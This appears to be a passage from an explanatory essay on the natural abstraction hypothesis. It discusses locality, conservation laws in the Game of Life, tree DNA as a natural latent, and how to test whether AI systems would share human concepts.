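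A market is another case where a small summary doesn't depend on long distances. Buyers and sellers of wheat on several continents may respond mainly to its price and hardly at all to one another individually. To that extent, the price acts like the mean field of a Curie–Weiss magnet. The comparison is approximate, since traders also watch the news and copy their competitors.

### Which universes would have familiar concepts?

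If people can build around locality so easily, how much of our conceptual scheme does it explain? A reader raised this question in June 2024, in the discussion of Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, by asking in which possible universes he would expect natural abstractions to hold. Wentworth's best guess was that the locality of physics in spacetime is the big factor. He would expect many similar high-level concepts, including minds, reasoning and sensing, in universes with very different physics, as long as cause and effect fit into four-dimensional spacetime in a similar way.

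Another participant replied that symmetries and conservation laws should matter too, and gave cellular automata as an example. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known one, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. The rule is therefore local, and influence can spread by at most one cell per step. A glider, a pattern of five live cells, travels diagonally across the grid and can carry information from one region to another. But two gliders can collide and leave nothing behind, so someone who later examines that part of the grid can't tell that they ever existed.

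In our universe, energy and momentum are conserved when two objects collide. The reply therefore fits Wentworth's own mathematics, in which conserved quantities carry information over long distances.

Reliable memory can also exist without conservation laws. Hobbyists have built working computers inside the Game of Life, which has no conserved energy, using streams of gliders as signals. But such machines need careful design, whereas a conservation law protects some information everywhere. A universe whose laws are local but lose information might have recognisable concepts only where something had evolved, or someone had built, a way to preserve it.

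Another suggestion in the discussion was to train AI models only on simulated environments with many more dimensions and see whether they form different concepts. Failing to find familiar concepts would be hard to interpret, though, because a simulation can differ from our world in many ways besides its number of dimensions.

The essay concerns a different doubt, that an AI's concepts will mostly be alien to people. Wentworth attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI alignment, and gives it a probability of about 10–20%. In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, but expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as "easy to understand". Another comment lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that don't depend on the mind in this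 way. If that is right, the locality of the outside world could help explain why agents share the concept of marriage, but not why they would share a concept of what is easy.

### Hidden insides with distant copies

If concepts keep only what is relevant far away, they might seem to describe only the outsides of things. One critic of the hypothesis gave the example of an iron nail. Someone could presumably make a nail of the same colour and weight from an alloy of other metals, and every such concept would then apply to both nails even though their insides differ.

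Wentworth answered a similar objection with the example of a tree species' typical DNA sequence. The sequence is inside the trees and mostly invisible from outside, and biologists had a concept of it well before they could read it in full. But many trees that are far apart have roughly the same sequence, so the same information is found in distant places.

Both trees inherited the information from common ancestors through a long series of seeds; it didn't travel from one living tree to the other. Every step was local in spacetime, and copying was accurate enough to preserve most of the sequence. Stephan Ossowski and colleagues estimated in 2010 that about seven DNA letters in a billion mutate per generation in thale cress, a small plant. At that rate, more than 99.99% of the letters would be unchanged after 10,000 generations.

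The typical sequence is also a plausible natural latent. A sample from a few trees is enough to estimate it, and given that sequence, the remaining peculiarities of one tree provide little information about those of an unrelated tree. Wentworth notes that "far apart" can apply on smaller scales too. The cells of a single tree contain copies of its DNA, and even a single strand could count as an example if it lasts long enough, because its earlier and later states share the sequence.

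The same answer applies to the nail. Its composition is the same throughout and stays the same for years, so someone who files off a sample today and someone who melts the nail down in ten years can agree that it is iron. People can also learn about the nail from its colour and weight at a distance.

For trees, nearness is best measured by relatedness rather than physical distance. Two pines on different continents may share more of their DNA than a pine and the oak beside it. A map of the forest would therefore be a poor guide to which trees carry the most information about each other's internal makeup, even though entirely local physics produced them.

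### Deriving locality or testing for natural latents

One could defend the hypothesis for large-scale things by deriving their locality from physics. A general theorem would cover systems that nobody has studied yet. But the shop and the magnet show that such a theorem can't hold for every local system and every choice of large-scale variables, so it would need conditions on what those variables may leave out.

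Van Enter and colleagues relay a philosophical version of this worry from a colleague in Rome. Scientists always leave out variables that seem unimportant when they build models, much as van Enter and colleagues left out three-quarters of the spins. One may hope this is harmless if the missing variables are only weakly linked to the rest, but in 1992 there seemed to be no rigorous theorems showing that it is. If the links are strong, any energy function for the remaining variables could be only an approximation.

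Alternatively, one can skip the derivation and look for natural latents directly among the large-scale variables. For the trees, one could read the DNA of two groups and check whether each group alone reveals the typical sequence, and whether the groups are independent given that sequence. If both groups came from the same valley, the second check might fail because they shared local variants, and the latent would then have to include those variants.

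Such a test works whether or not interactions are local, and it allows for approximation from the start, but its results depend on which variables are chosen. In his slides, Wentworth says that people can pick the chunks of the world so that the summaries are low-dimensional, and that something like this must be true pretty often for science to work. The success of science is good evidence that suitable chunks exist. But scientists look for chunks that are easy to summarise, so their success doesn't show that most ways of dividing up the world would work, or that a different kind of agent would choose the same chunks.

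Testing also covers only the conditions that the data contain. No sample of a cold magnet would include the chessboard pattern, so a test on the kept spins would show that distant ones hardly matter. An experimenter who held the spins in that pattern, and gave the hidden ones time to settle, would find that the ring controls the centre. Agents create arrangements that would practically never arise by chance all the time, such as telephone networks.
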